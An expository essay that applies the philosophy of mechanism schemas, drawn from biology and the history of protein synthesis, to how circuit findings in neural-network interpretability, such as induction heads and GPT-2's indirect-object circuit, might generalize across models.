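# Mechanism schemas: how explanations of particular mechanisms generalize, in biology and in neural network circuits

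## Mechanisms, schemas, sketches and neural network circuits

A mechanism schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism. Scientists draw it from particular cases and fill in the details for new ones. The term comes from the "new mechanists", philosophers of science who, from the 1990s on, based their account of explanation on how biologists work. They hold that biology gets much of its generality from such schemas and rather little from universal laws. Since about 2020, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the computations inside trained neural networks, have described structures they call circuits. They face a similar problem in generalizing from one case to many.

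Biologists seldom study a process everywhere it occurs. Much of the research on neural transmission used the squid giant axon because its size made it easy to work on. Many studies of how cells extract energy from food used cow hearts, which slaughterhouses could supply (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, *Explanation*, 2005). Molecular biologists generally preferred bacteria and the viruses that infect them. Interpretability researchers also start with systems that are practical to study. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks.

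Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what researchers can infer about other networks from a circuit analysis of one. For example, if they find a circuit in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, which other models probably have it, and what would justify thinking so? Trott's unit of study is the model instance, which is a single network fixed by its architecture, starting parameters and training data. Mapping the circuit is enough to characterize one instance, but researchers who want to generalize have a sample of one from a population that nobody has properly defined.

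### What a mechanism is

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from starting conditions to finishing conditions. One of their examples is chemical transmission at a synapse, the narrow gap between one nerve cell and the next. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors on the second cell. The second cell then depolarizes, meaning that the voltage across its membrane shifts in the positive direction.

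The entities here are the cells, transmitter molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. Machamer and colleagues insist on including both, because a list of parts and their properties leaves out how one stage brings about the next. Organization covers the location, shape and orientation of the parts, and the order, rate and duration of their activities. For example, two neurons that are too far apart could not signal by diffusion, even if their receptors were good.

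A complete description also has what the three philosophers call productive continuity, meaning that each stage produces the next without a gap. In a diagram such as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say which activity an arrow stands for. "Regular" means that the mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part.

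Other philosophers have found this definition too narrow. Bechtel and Abrahamsen worry that talk of start and finish keeps attention on linear processes, when many biological mechanisms respond continuously to a larger system around them. The 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a widely accepted "minimal" definition, in which a mechanism consists of entities whose activities and interactions, through their organization, are responsible for a phenomenon. This definition drops the requirement of regularity to include mechanisms that work only once or irregularly.

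Mechanisms nest inside one another. Depolarization, for example, is one stage of chemical transmission and has its own mechanism. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at roughly −70 millivolts relative to the outside. The membrane contains channel proteins that can open to let sodium ions through. In the idealized account that Machamer and colleagues take from a textbook, a spreading depolarization repels the positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped stretch of the channel protein. The stretch rotates and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium. Sodium ions flow into the neuron, and its voltage rises to a peak of about +50 millivolts.

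The opening of the channel is part of depolarization, which is part of chemical transmission, which is part of most higher-level mechanisms in the central nervous system. A "level" in this sense is a relation between a working part and the whole it works in, rather than a layer of nature where everything is about the same size.

Explaining mechanisms in terms of lower-level ones has to stop somewhere, and Machamer and colleagues call the stopping point "bottoming out". Researchers in each field stop at entities and activities that they regard as unproblematic for their purposes. Molecular biologists usually stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions, and at a few kinds of activity such as fitting, bonding and diffusing. They rarely go on to the quantum mechanics of a chemical bond, though they might do so to explain a stubborn anomaly. The stopping point can move as a field changes.

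### Schemas and sketches

Scientists are usually interested in a type of synapse rather than every detail of one synapse in one animal. Machamer and colleagues use the term "mechanism schema" for a truncated, abstract description that can be filled in with known parts and activities. Filling it in for a particular case is called instantiation. One way to write a schema is to start with a well-understood case and replace a constant with a variable, so that a particular sequence of DNA bases becomes any sequence. Enough of these replacements produce a schema as sparse as DNA → RNA → protein.

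Researchers can fill in a schema of this kind with a specific DNA sequence to predict the order of amino acids in the resulting protein. They can apply the sodium-channel schema to a given nerve cell to explain why that cell depolarized. A schema also serves as a plan for experiments in which a technician picks a physical instance of each entity, lets the mechanism run, and interferes with one part to see whether the end state changes as expected. When a prediction fails, researchers can look for the stage at fault and revise only that stage.

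A mechanism sketch can look much like a schema on paper, since both leave things out. Somebody could supply the details that a schema omits, but nobody can yet fill the gaps in a sketch. The biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of protein synthesis, for example, included a source of energy but no activity that could put the amino acids in order.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this distinction is too sharp, because completeness comes in degrees. It also notes that words like "activate" and "inhibitor" often stand in for something not yet discovered. The same problem can arise in neural networks. A well-known account of how GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence includes a step called "subject inhibition", but the label alone does not show whether the activity it names has been worked out.

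### Abstraction and scope

A schema's abstraction, which concerns how much detail it includes, is separate from its scope, the range of cases in which it can be instantiated. Machamer and colleagues illustrate the difference with three schemas for making protein.

| Schema | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| DNA → RNA → protein | Most protein synthesis in most species |
| RNA → protein | Some RNA viruses |
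| RNA → DNA → RNA → protein | RNA retroviruses |

All three are about equally abstract, but the first covers nearly all life on Earth and the other two cover some viruses. One can also describe a single instance in more or less detail without claiming anything about other instances.

Removing a detail from a description can never shrink the set of cases that fit it, so abstraction is easy to confuse with scope. But how many new cases fit, if any, depends on the world. Suppose a researcher replaces "the fifth attention head in layer 3" with "some head in an early layer". The description is now more abstract, but whether any other network contains such a head is as uncertain as before.

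### Why laws do little of the work

On an older view in the philosophy of science, explaining an event means deriving it from a law and the particular circumstances. The explanation generalizes because the law is already general. Newton's first law, for example, applies to every body on which no force acts, so nobody has to check each body separately.

Machamer and colleagues think that universal laws in this sense have few applications, if any, in neurobiology or molecular biology. They accept that laws sometimes help, as Ohm's law does in describing aspects of neurotransmission. But no law describes the regularities with which proteins bind to regions of DNA, and biologists still explain that binding. They also argue that activities already serve the purpose for which philosophers wanted laws. For example, a biologist can say that if one base in a gene were different, and protein synthesis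 ran as usual, the protein would bind its target more tightly. Knowledge of the mechanism supports that claim, and in their view a further law behind the mechanism would add nothing.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that a lawlike regularity may itself need explaining. In the last phase of cellular respiration, the ratio of oxygen molecules consumed to molecules of ATP (the cell's energy store) produced does not exceed 1:3. They explain that this is because the main mechanism of ATP formation occurs three times in the sequence of reactions. Calling the ratio a law would not explain why it holds. They also searched journal article titles and found 302 that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it. These counts are good evidence of how biologists talk, which is only indirect evidence of what makes an explanation work.

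Without laws, researchers have to establish how far an explanation generalizes. Bechtel and Abrahamsen compare the situation to everyday concepts. People treat a robin as a typical bird and a penguin as an odd one, without relying on a strict definition. Similarly, researchers work out a mechanism in one organism, look at its counterpart in another organ or species, and record how the two differ. A minor part may be missing, or an operation may run slightly differently. Researchers include these variations in the description of the mechanism, whereas a law would need further conditions on when it applies.

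Any two things resemble each other in endlessly many respects, an objection to relying on similarity that goes back to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Bechtel and Abrahamsen answer that scientists seem to have an intuitive sense of which respects matter, even without a precise measure. That intuition may be good enough in an old field with well-studied cases, but it is less reassuring for neural networks, where Trott finds no settled view of what would make two circuits "the same".

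Extrapolation also risks being circular. To carry a result from a model organism to a new target, a researcher must know that the two are alike in the relevant causal respects. But learning that seems to require already knowing how the target works, which is what the researcher wanted to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's proposed solution, which is to compare the two mechanisms at selected key points without tracing either one in full.

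### Networks, circuits and interventions

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a great many small steps. Its basic unit, loosely called a neuron, takes in numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

The result, *a*, is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes activations from earlier layers as input. Engineers choose the architecture, but training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

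Nobody, therefore, wrote the procedure that the finished network carries out, even though anyone with access can read every number in it. A gap in a sketch of a network usually means that nobody knows what some of these known parts do together, whereas Zamecnik's diagram lacked parts that biochemists had not yet discovered.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-2 and its relatives predict the next token. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token's position and updates it layer by layer. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For each position *i*, a head assigns every available position *j* a share *A*(*i*, *j*), with the shares adding up to one, and brings in information from them in those proportions.

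Some attention heads attend in recognizable patterns. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model from Google, in which Clark and colleagues found that some heads attended to the direct objects of verbs and others to the determiners of nouns, matching such grammatical relations with over 75% accuracy. A simpler kind, the previous-token head, gives most of its weight to the token immediately before.

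A feature is a property that a network's activations encode, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, follow the common practice of defining a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons, rather than as a single neuron. They treat the network as a graph, with components as nodes *V* and weighted connections as edges *E*. A circuit is a subgraph, with nodes *V*_C ⊆ *V* and edges *E*_C ⊆ *E*, that carries out a coherent computation.

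The induction circuit is a standard example. Suppose token B follows token A in a text, and A later appears again. A previous-token head has already added to B's position the information that A came just before it. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer uses this information to attend to B's position and makes B a more likely prediction for the next token. This description isn't specific to any network, so it has the form of a schema (leaving aside whether circuits are mechanisms in the philosophers' sense). To instantiate it in GPT-2, one has to specify which heads fill the two roles.

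Researchers identify such roles largely by interfering. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and shows what the network does without it. Biologists do much the same when they inhibit a part of a cell. Patching replaces a component's activation with one recorded on a different input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the usual procedure as three runs:

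1. In the clean run, the network processes an input that it handles correctly, say "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it processes an altered input, say with "Colosseum" in place of "Eiffel Tower", which spoils the original answer.
3. In the patched run, it processes the altered input again, but one component receives its saved activation from the clean run.

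If the answer moves back towards Paris, that component probably carries information about which landmark the text mentions. One common score is the share of the lost behaviour that returns:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the network's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" measures 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes the reverse swap, which puts corrupted activations into a normal run to see how much the prediction worsens. Roughly, the first method tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour, and the second tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The results also depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the component and the measure of success, a caution that *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats from earlier work on method.

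### From one circuit to a general claim

Generalizing from a patched component in one network to many networks takes several steps. Researchers first have to find a candidate circuit in a single network and check it there, because a schema based on a mistaken description will repeat the mistake in every new case. Only after that should they abstract from the description. They then need to identify what the abstraction left out, since a detail that made no difference in the first network may matter in the second. Next, they set the scope by saying in advance which other networks should contain the circuit, and why. They test the schema by looking for the circuit in networks they didn't use to write it. Schemas that pass can be combined. In biology, Machamer and colleagues observe, neurobiologists and molecular biologists use the word "theory" for hierarchies of mechanism schemas, most of which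 don't hold universally.

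## Deciding whether a network circuit counts as a mechanism

Any small set of a network's nodes and connections forms a subgraph, so almost the only restriction in the definition of a circuit is that it must perform a coherent computation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka connect circuits to philosophy through Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, which is close to the minimal one. Other researchers may have a different definition in mind, since *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Whether a circuit counts as a mechanism matters for generalization because mechanism schemas are abstracted from mechanisms.

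### The case for treating circuits as mechanisms

Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), argues that interpretability researchers already work the way the new mechanists describe. He sets out three strategies, drawing on Bechtel and several co-authors, including Robert Richardson. Decomposition divides a system into candidate parts and its overall task into smaller operations. Localization assigns each operation to a part and requires evidence that something in the system performs it. Recomposition puts the parts back together in a working model.

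His best example is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges. They sorted the neurons in the network's first five convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) into families and traced the weights between families back to the input. On their account, filters for simple striped patterns combine into detectors for rough lines, then for lines and early curves, and finally for full curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account, and its curve detectors responded to synthetic images much as the trained ones did. A badly mistaken account would probably have failed this test, although different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

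Rabiza also uses a 2023 study from Anthropic, in which Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a small language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes each pattern of activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It extracted more than 4,000 of these directions, called features, from a layer of 512 neurons, and a human rater found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. Ease of interpretation is weak evidence for localization, since a part can be easy to label without doing what the label suggests. The study provides stronger evidence by showing that activating particular features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

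Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include mechanism in their definition of the field, which they say produces model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations. A model-level explanation concerns only the network, not the search tools, prompting methods and other software around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that exist, rather than merely offering a helpful rule of thumb. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process step by step without gaps, an idea similar to Machamer and colleagues' productive continuity. A falsifiable explanation could turn out to be wrong.

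This definition excludes correlations, general laws and appeals to purpose. It also limits what a circuit can explain. If a chatbot answers a question by running several models and a web search, a complete account of one of those models may explain little of what the chatbot does.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, make the more modest claim that philosophy can clear up confusions in the field. For instance, a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, yet researchers often contrast looking inside a network with studying its behaviour. Behaviour, including odd failures, can help show which algorithm a network uses. A model that completes repeated sequences through an induction circuit, for example, should also complete repeated sequences of nonsense words.

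The word "feature" can also cause confusion, because it sometimes means a pattern of activity and sometimes means what the pattern represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. If a pattern represents the Golden Gate Bridge, the bridge is the content, and it is not inside the network. Only the vehicle can be part of a mechanism, because only the vehicle affects other activations. Two networks could represent the same content with different vehicles, so showing that both represent it doesn't establish that they share a circuit.

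### Mathematical objects and physical mechanisms

One objection is that a neural network is a function from numbers to numbers, and functions do not push, bind or release anything. In Rabiza's version, a network's specification is incomplete because it leaves out the hardware, while a full mechanistic explanation should include the structure of the working parts. Networks usually run as matrix multiplications on general-purpose chips, which have no physical node for each artificial neuron.

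Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks mathematical objects, but they define ontic explanations as consisting of "real, physical entities". These statements are consistent only if the explanation is about a network running on a machine. That is also the natural way to understand ablation experiments. A researcher who ablates an attention head changes numbers in a running program, and the processor then computes something different, whereas changing a mathematical function just defines another function.

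Rabiza's reply draws on the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's account of computation, in which different physical media can carry out the same computation if they have enough distinguishable states and the right organization. A circuit description therefore constrains the hardware without specifying it. Hardware details matter only in special cases, such as when a phone runs a large model too slowly. Rabiza calls the circuit description a mechanism sketch because it deliberately omits some structure. In Machamer and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a schema, since engineers could supply the missing hardware details.

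This reply seems good enough for generalizing, though a circuit retains little of the location, shape and orientation of the parts beyond which component feeds which. But mathematics alone gives no explanation. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, point out that one could write a whole language model as one enormous formula, and that this would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context.

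### Neurons, heads or learned features

Researchers can divide the same network into neurons, attention heads or learned features, and each division gives a different list of parts. Sparse autoencoders make this problem worse through "feature splitting". Depending on its settings, an autoencoder finds a few broad features or many narrow ones in the same activations, and nobody has a principled way to choose between the two sets.

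Williams and colleagues reply that this is a problem only for those who expect one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and the best one may depend on the purpose.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation, given by its internal computations, and that researchers try to match this explanation. The disagreement is smaller in practice than it looks, because they also accept that the best explanation for a human depends on that person's concepts and goals, and they note that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are sparse (few are active at once) and correspond to directions.

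Pluralism answers the objection, but it makes generalization harder. If one group describes a circuit in terms of attention heads and another in terms of features, they may be unable to tell whether they have found the same thing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis. When researchers find a neuron that responds selectively to something, they should check whether the other neurons in the population also carry that information. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables after excluding the selective neurons. When researchers find a pattern across many neurons, they should check whether a few of those neurons are enough to carry the information.

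### Overlapping parts and near-decomposability

A more serious worry is that a network may have no separable parts. In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein describes the philosopher Michael Silberstein's argument that features of the whole brain network shape what each region does, so dividing the brain into parts and assigning them operations won't explain its behaviour. Mechanists could loosen their definition to include such systems, but then almost anything would count as a mechanism.

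Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, worked out when it is reasonable to divide a system. Picture a building with well-insulated rooms, each containing cubicles with thin partitions. The temperature evens out within each room in hours and across the building in days. More generally, let *r*ᵢⱼ be the strength of element *i*'s effect on element *j*. A system is nearly decomposable if its elements fall into groups such that

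|*r*ᵢⱼ| < *ε* whenever *i* and *j* are in different groups,

where *ε* is small compared with the typical interaction inside a group. In the short run, each group then behaves almost independently. In the long run, it depends on the others only in an aggregate way, as a room depends on the average temperature next door. Bechtel and Richardson treat decomposition and localization as heuristics, which tend to work when a system is nearly decomposable and can mislead when it isn't.

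A transformer's architecture does little to insulate its parts from each other. Attention heads read from and add to the same running lists of numbers, so a head can affect any head in a later layer. If the network is nearly decomposable, its trained weights must be the reason. One reasonable measure of *r*ᵢⱼ is how much disabling *i* changes the activity of *j*. In the induction circuit, the induction head should depend on the previous-token head only for information about which token came before. If researchers scrambled everything else that the earlier head writes, the induction head's activity should stay the same.

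Whether a circuit counts as a mechanism also depends on which units we treat as its parts. Suppose two neurons have activations *n*₁ = *x* − *y* and *n*₂ = *x* + *y*, and one task uses *x* while another uses *y*. Later layers recover *x* as (*n*₁ + *n*₂)/2 and *y* as (*n*₂ − *n*₁)/2, so setting *n*₁ to zero damages both tasks. But removing *x* from both neurons damages only the first task.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) generalizes this point. A network has "orthogonal modularity" if rotating its activation space reveals functionally independent subspaces. "Linear modularity" allows a wider range of transformations, so the directions need not be at right angles. A flexible enough search might find meaningless separations, so ablation is used to check whether the functions are independent.

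Tangled neurons alone therefore don't show that a network fails the test. Researchers would have to try neurons, heads and learned directions as the parts, and find each time that disabling one part disturbs the supposedly separate parts about as much as the part itself. If the effect of disabling two parts together bore no relation to the effects of disabling each one alone, that would be further evidence of failure.

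Some networks come close to failing. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) reports attempts to separate classifiers into components for particular classes while preserving the boundaries between those classes. Language transformers were the easiest to separate, and vision transformers met only some of the conditions. Convolutional networks largely could not be separated this way, because the computation that distinguishes their classes is diffuse. This may count against Rabiza's best example, since InceptionV1 is also convolutional. But the curve study concerned an early visual feature, and a network may separate cleanly for one phenomenon and badly for another.

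Redundancy makes the test harder to interpret. Millière and Buckner cite several studies in which researchers disabled many attention heads with little observable effect. Hu and colleagues add that later components can partly compensate for a missing head, by an amount that varies with the input. A small effect may therefore mean either that the head does nothing or that other components compensated for its loss.

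Hu and colleagues describe a similar case from neuroscience, a 2016 experiment on mice in which activity in both halves of a motor region predicted the animal's next movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. This suggests that either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. The overlap was part of the mechanism's organization, and the experimenters found it by disabling the halves separately and together.

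This also partly answers the charge of triviality. Hochstein gives fluids as a doubtful case of a mechanism because swapping their molecules would not change the flow. Swapping the two heads of an induction circuit would break it, since the induction head would then run before the information it needs was available.

### Franklin-Hall's complaint

Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no good way to tell proper explanations from bad ones. She gives three bad explanations of why a neuron releases neurotransmitter after exposure to it. One cites a vibration of the membrane that always accompanies the exposure but doesn't affect the release. Another divides the neuron into quarters, each of which changes the state of the next. The last describes every atom. To exclude these, mechanists say that an explanation should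 cite causes, use the proper parts and stay at the right level. Franklin-Hall calls these principles promissory notes, because mechanists have not said what the principles require.

The complaint about causation is weakest for networks. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which *X* directly causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* with everything else held fixed. Interpretability researchers can hold everything else fixed exactly, which biologists can rarely do. Franklin-Hall thinks borrowing such an account is reasonable, but gives the mechanists no credit for it.

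Her complaint about parts is harder to answer. Craver requires that a part have stable properties and occur under normal conditions, and that scientists can detect it in several independent ways and manipulate it to affect other things. He adds "mutual manipulability", meaning that changing the part can change the behaviour of the whole, and that setting off the behaviour can change what the part does. Quarter-neurons pass all of these tests, and so would the blocks if someone divided a twelve-layer transformer into four blocks of three layers.

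The tests are slightly more useful for choosing between heads and features. Hu and colleagues report that separately trained sparse autoencoders can produce different individual features, while the subspaces those features occupy stay reproducible. This is a reason not to treat a single learned feature as a part until more than one autoencoder has produced it. Heads pass easily, but mostly because engineers built them into the network, and the three-layer blocks pass just as easily.

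The advice to explain a behaviour one level down doesn't settle the matter either. One attention head can contribute to many features and one feature can draw on many heads, so neither is a component of the other. Mechanists could defer to the parts that scientists accept, but Franklin-Hall objects that they would then only be reporting scientific practice. Interpretability researchers don't yet have a settled practice to report.

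The aim of generalizing partly settles which parts to choose. Breadth alone isn't enough, because a schema of four blocks in a row would fit almost any deep network but wouldn't help a researcher work out what to change to stop a model from repeating a sequence. A description in terms of heads or features might. A sensible rule is to prefer parts that recur in other networks and also support specific predictions, such as which change would stop the repetition. Franklin-Hall could reply that somebody still has to decide which predictions matter. Williams and colleagues would accept that, and it seems unavoidable. The choice between heads and features then depends on experiments and may differ between behaviours.

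### What must hold before writing a schema

Before anyone abstracts a schema from a circuit, they should be able to say yes to the following:

1. The phenomenon is specific enough that an experiment could show that the circuit doesn't produce it.
2. The parts are vehicles that a researcher can locate in the network, and at least one other way of dividing it has had a fair trial.
3. Interventions show that the behaviour depends on what the parts carry. It is not enough that a researcher can decode the information from them.
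4. Each part has a stated activity, which predicts what should change when someone alters the part and what should stay the same.
5. Interactions within the parts are stronger than those between them, and the description accounts for any redundancy or compensation.
6. The description has no gaps that would make it a sketch.

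## Finding the mechanism in a single case

The conditions above apply to a finished description, but researchers first have to find one. Darden (2002), in *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms*, describes three ways to construct a candidate mechanism: schema instantiation, modular subassembly, and forward and backward chaining. She drew them from past cases in biology and calls them "compiled hindsight". She offers them as advice and doesn't claim that the scientists in her examples reasoned this way, or that her list is complete. The strategies cover only the construction of a hypothesis, which researchers test and revise later.

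### Darden's three strategies

In schema instantiation, a researcher takes an abstract description from another case and fills in its roles. Darden's main example is selection. A selection mechanism produces variants, then exposes them to some challenge, so that some benefit more than others. If the variants are organisms, this is natural selection. With a drought and a supply of hard seeds as the challenge, it explains the stout beaks of some Galápagos finches.

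Immunologists faced a problem of the same form in explaining how the body makes antibodies that fit a germ it has never encountered. According to the clonal selection theory, the body produces many different cells, each with its own antibody. The germ binds to the few cells whose antibodies happen to fit it, and those cells multiply. As with the finch's stout beak, the right antibody arises without instruction.

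This strategy suits a phenomenon that resembles one already explained. Each empty role in the schema also shows researchers what they still need to find. Darden cites the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, who observed molecular biology laboratories and found that researchers took their analogies from their own or neighbouring fields. They used more distant analogies mainly to explain a point to others.

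The strategy goes wrong when the schema has no role for something that matters. To explain how cells make molecules that take energy to build, biochemists usually filled in a schema like this one:

reactants + energy + enzymes → high-energy intermediate + enzymes → product

DNA and RNA are neither reactants nor products in protein synthesis, so the schema has no place for them. A biochemist could fill every role in it and still not know what determines the order of the amino acids.

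Modular subassembly means building a hypothesis out of known components. It works best in a field with well-studied parts that turn up repeatedly, such as receptors or enzymes in biology, where evolution often reuses parts. One such part is reverse transcriptase, an enzyme discovered in 1970 that copies RNA into DNA. Retroviruses use it to get their genes into a host's DNA.

Researchers may be tempted to use a known part where it doesn't belong. In 1988, Cairns and colleagues reported that *E. coli* bacteria seemed to produce additional helpful mutations in response to a challenge. They proposed, as one possible mechanism, that the bacteria make varied RNAs, monitor which one helps, and use reverse transcriptase to copy it into their DNA. Nobody explained how the bacteria would do the monitoring, and later research found that reverse transcriptase was not involved.

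Researchers use chaining to work out a mechanism one stage at a time. In forward chaining, they start from an early stage and infer what its parts could do next. For example, each base in DNA forms weak hydrogen bonds with one particular partner, so if the double helix opened, each strand could line up the bases for a new partner strand. Watson and Crick hinted at this when they published the structure in 1953. In backward chaining, researchers start from a late stage and infer what could have produced it.

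Researchers can use chaining whenever they know something about any stage, so it is the natural choice when they have neither a suitable schema nor familiar modules. But different stages could often lead to the same result, and researchers tend to think of the kinds of parts and activities already known in their field.

### Protein synthesis from both ends

In *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, Darden and Craver use this case to illustrate schema instantiation and chaining. The biochemists worked backwards from the finished protein, a chain of amino acids joined by strong bonds. Forming these bonds takes energy, so an energy-rich form of the amino acids should come just before the bonds form.

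Zamecnik's 1953 diagram accordingly shows the production of ATP, the activation of amino acids, and the microsomes (cell particles that include ribosomes) where the protein forms. It leaves out the ordering step and nucleic acids, although biochemists knew that microsomes contained RNA. Zamecnik had more in mind than the diagram shows. Machamer and colleagues quote his later recollection that his group had known since 1944 that DNA needed a role.

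Molecular biologists worked forwards from DNA. The physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped gaps in the double helix. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, explains that this idea was attractive partly because the bases around a gap could combine in 20 ways and proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid. Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so his February 1954 scheme placed the gaps in RNA instead. The bases around each gap would determine its shape, the matching amino acid would drop in, and neighbouring amino acids would bond. The scheme supplied the ordering step that Zamecnik's diagram lacked.

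Gamow's proposal was also wrong. In early 1955, Crick pointed out that nucleic acids have no surface features that could tell apart similar amino acids such as valine and leucine, but DNA does have a specific pattern of hydrogen bonds. He therefore proposed that a different enzyme attaches each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which then bonds to the matching place on the template. Gamow and Crick both reasoned forwards from nucleic acids, but Gamow relied on fitting shapes together and Crick on hydrogen bonding.

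More evidence against the holes came in 1958. DNA from different species differed greatly in its bases, but the RNA in their ribosomes, which contain most of a cell's RNA, was very similar. Such similar ribosomes probably couldn't have holes different enough to produce such different proteins.

Meanwhile, the biochemists found Crick's adaptors without looking for them. Philip Siekevitz, in Zamecnik's laboratory, had separated ground-up rat liver into fractions in a centrifuge. No fraction could make protein alone, but the microsomes could when he added back the fluid left over from the separation, so the fluid had to contain something necessary. In 1955, Mahlon Hoagland reported enzymes in the fluid that activate amino acids. In 1957, Hoagland, Zamecnik and Mary Stephenson reported that the activated amino acids attach to small RNA molecules, now called transfer RNA, before joining the protein.

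Crick didn't recognize transfer RNAs as his adaptors at first, because he expected an adaptor to be about three bases long and they seemed to have about sixty. He suggested that the cell cuts transfer RNA into smaller pieces, and Hoagland and Zamecnik's laboratory searched for these until 1960 without success.

The template had still not been identified, because most researchers took it to be the RNA in the ribosomes. Two 1961 papers in *Nature*, described in the online history *Crick Protein Synthesis*, gave evidence for a short-lived intermediate, messenger RNA, which is a copy of the DNA sequence. Transfer RNAs carry amino acids to the messenger RNA and attach to it by hydrogen bonds, which puts the amino acids in order. The ribosome is a general-purpose site that holds these molecules in position.

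Fry gives a less tidy account of this history, arguing that Hoagland and Zamecnik had no guiding theory and finding no record of anyone trying to test Crick's hypothesis. Hoagland first heard of it from Watson in late 1956. Fry's account weakens the case that Darden's strategies lead to discoveries, though it doesn't contradict her, since she offers advice rather than history.

Fry probably overstates the case. Zamecnik's diagram included the activation of amino acids about two years before Hoagland reported the enzymes, so the biochemists had some idea of what to look for. But reasoning backwards from the protein did not suggest RNA. They found it because they had separated the whole cell into fractions and tested what each one contributed. Chaining narrows a search, but researchers still need experiments broad enough to find a part that their reasoning left out.

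### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) has become a standard example of tracing a circuit by hand. The network was GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. Its task was to supply the next word after text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object.

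They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. For each sentence, they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's. Logits are the scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the output and work back. Ordinary patching has a drawback here, because a head may affect the output directly or through other heads, and the result combines the two. They therefore introduced path patching, which works as follows:

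1. Run the network on the original sentence, and on a version with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John.
2. Choose a head and a target, such as the output or a later head.
3. Rerun the original sentence, but let the target receive the chosen head's activity from the altered sentence. The heads in between keep their original activity.
4. Let everything after the target run as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference.

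With the output as the target, patching three heads in late layers greatly reduced the preference for Mary. On average, these heads gave the correct name 0.59 of their attention. To check what they do with a name, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. The name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called the three heads Name Movers. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, make the model less likely to predict the name they attend to.

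Since a Name Mover copies whichever name it attends to, something else has to direct it to Mary. A head compares a query, computed at its current position, with a key at each position available to it, and the results determine where it attends. It then retrieves information, called a value, from those positions. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the Name Movers' queries and found four important heads. Altering these paths made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

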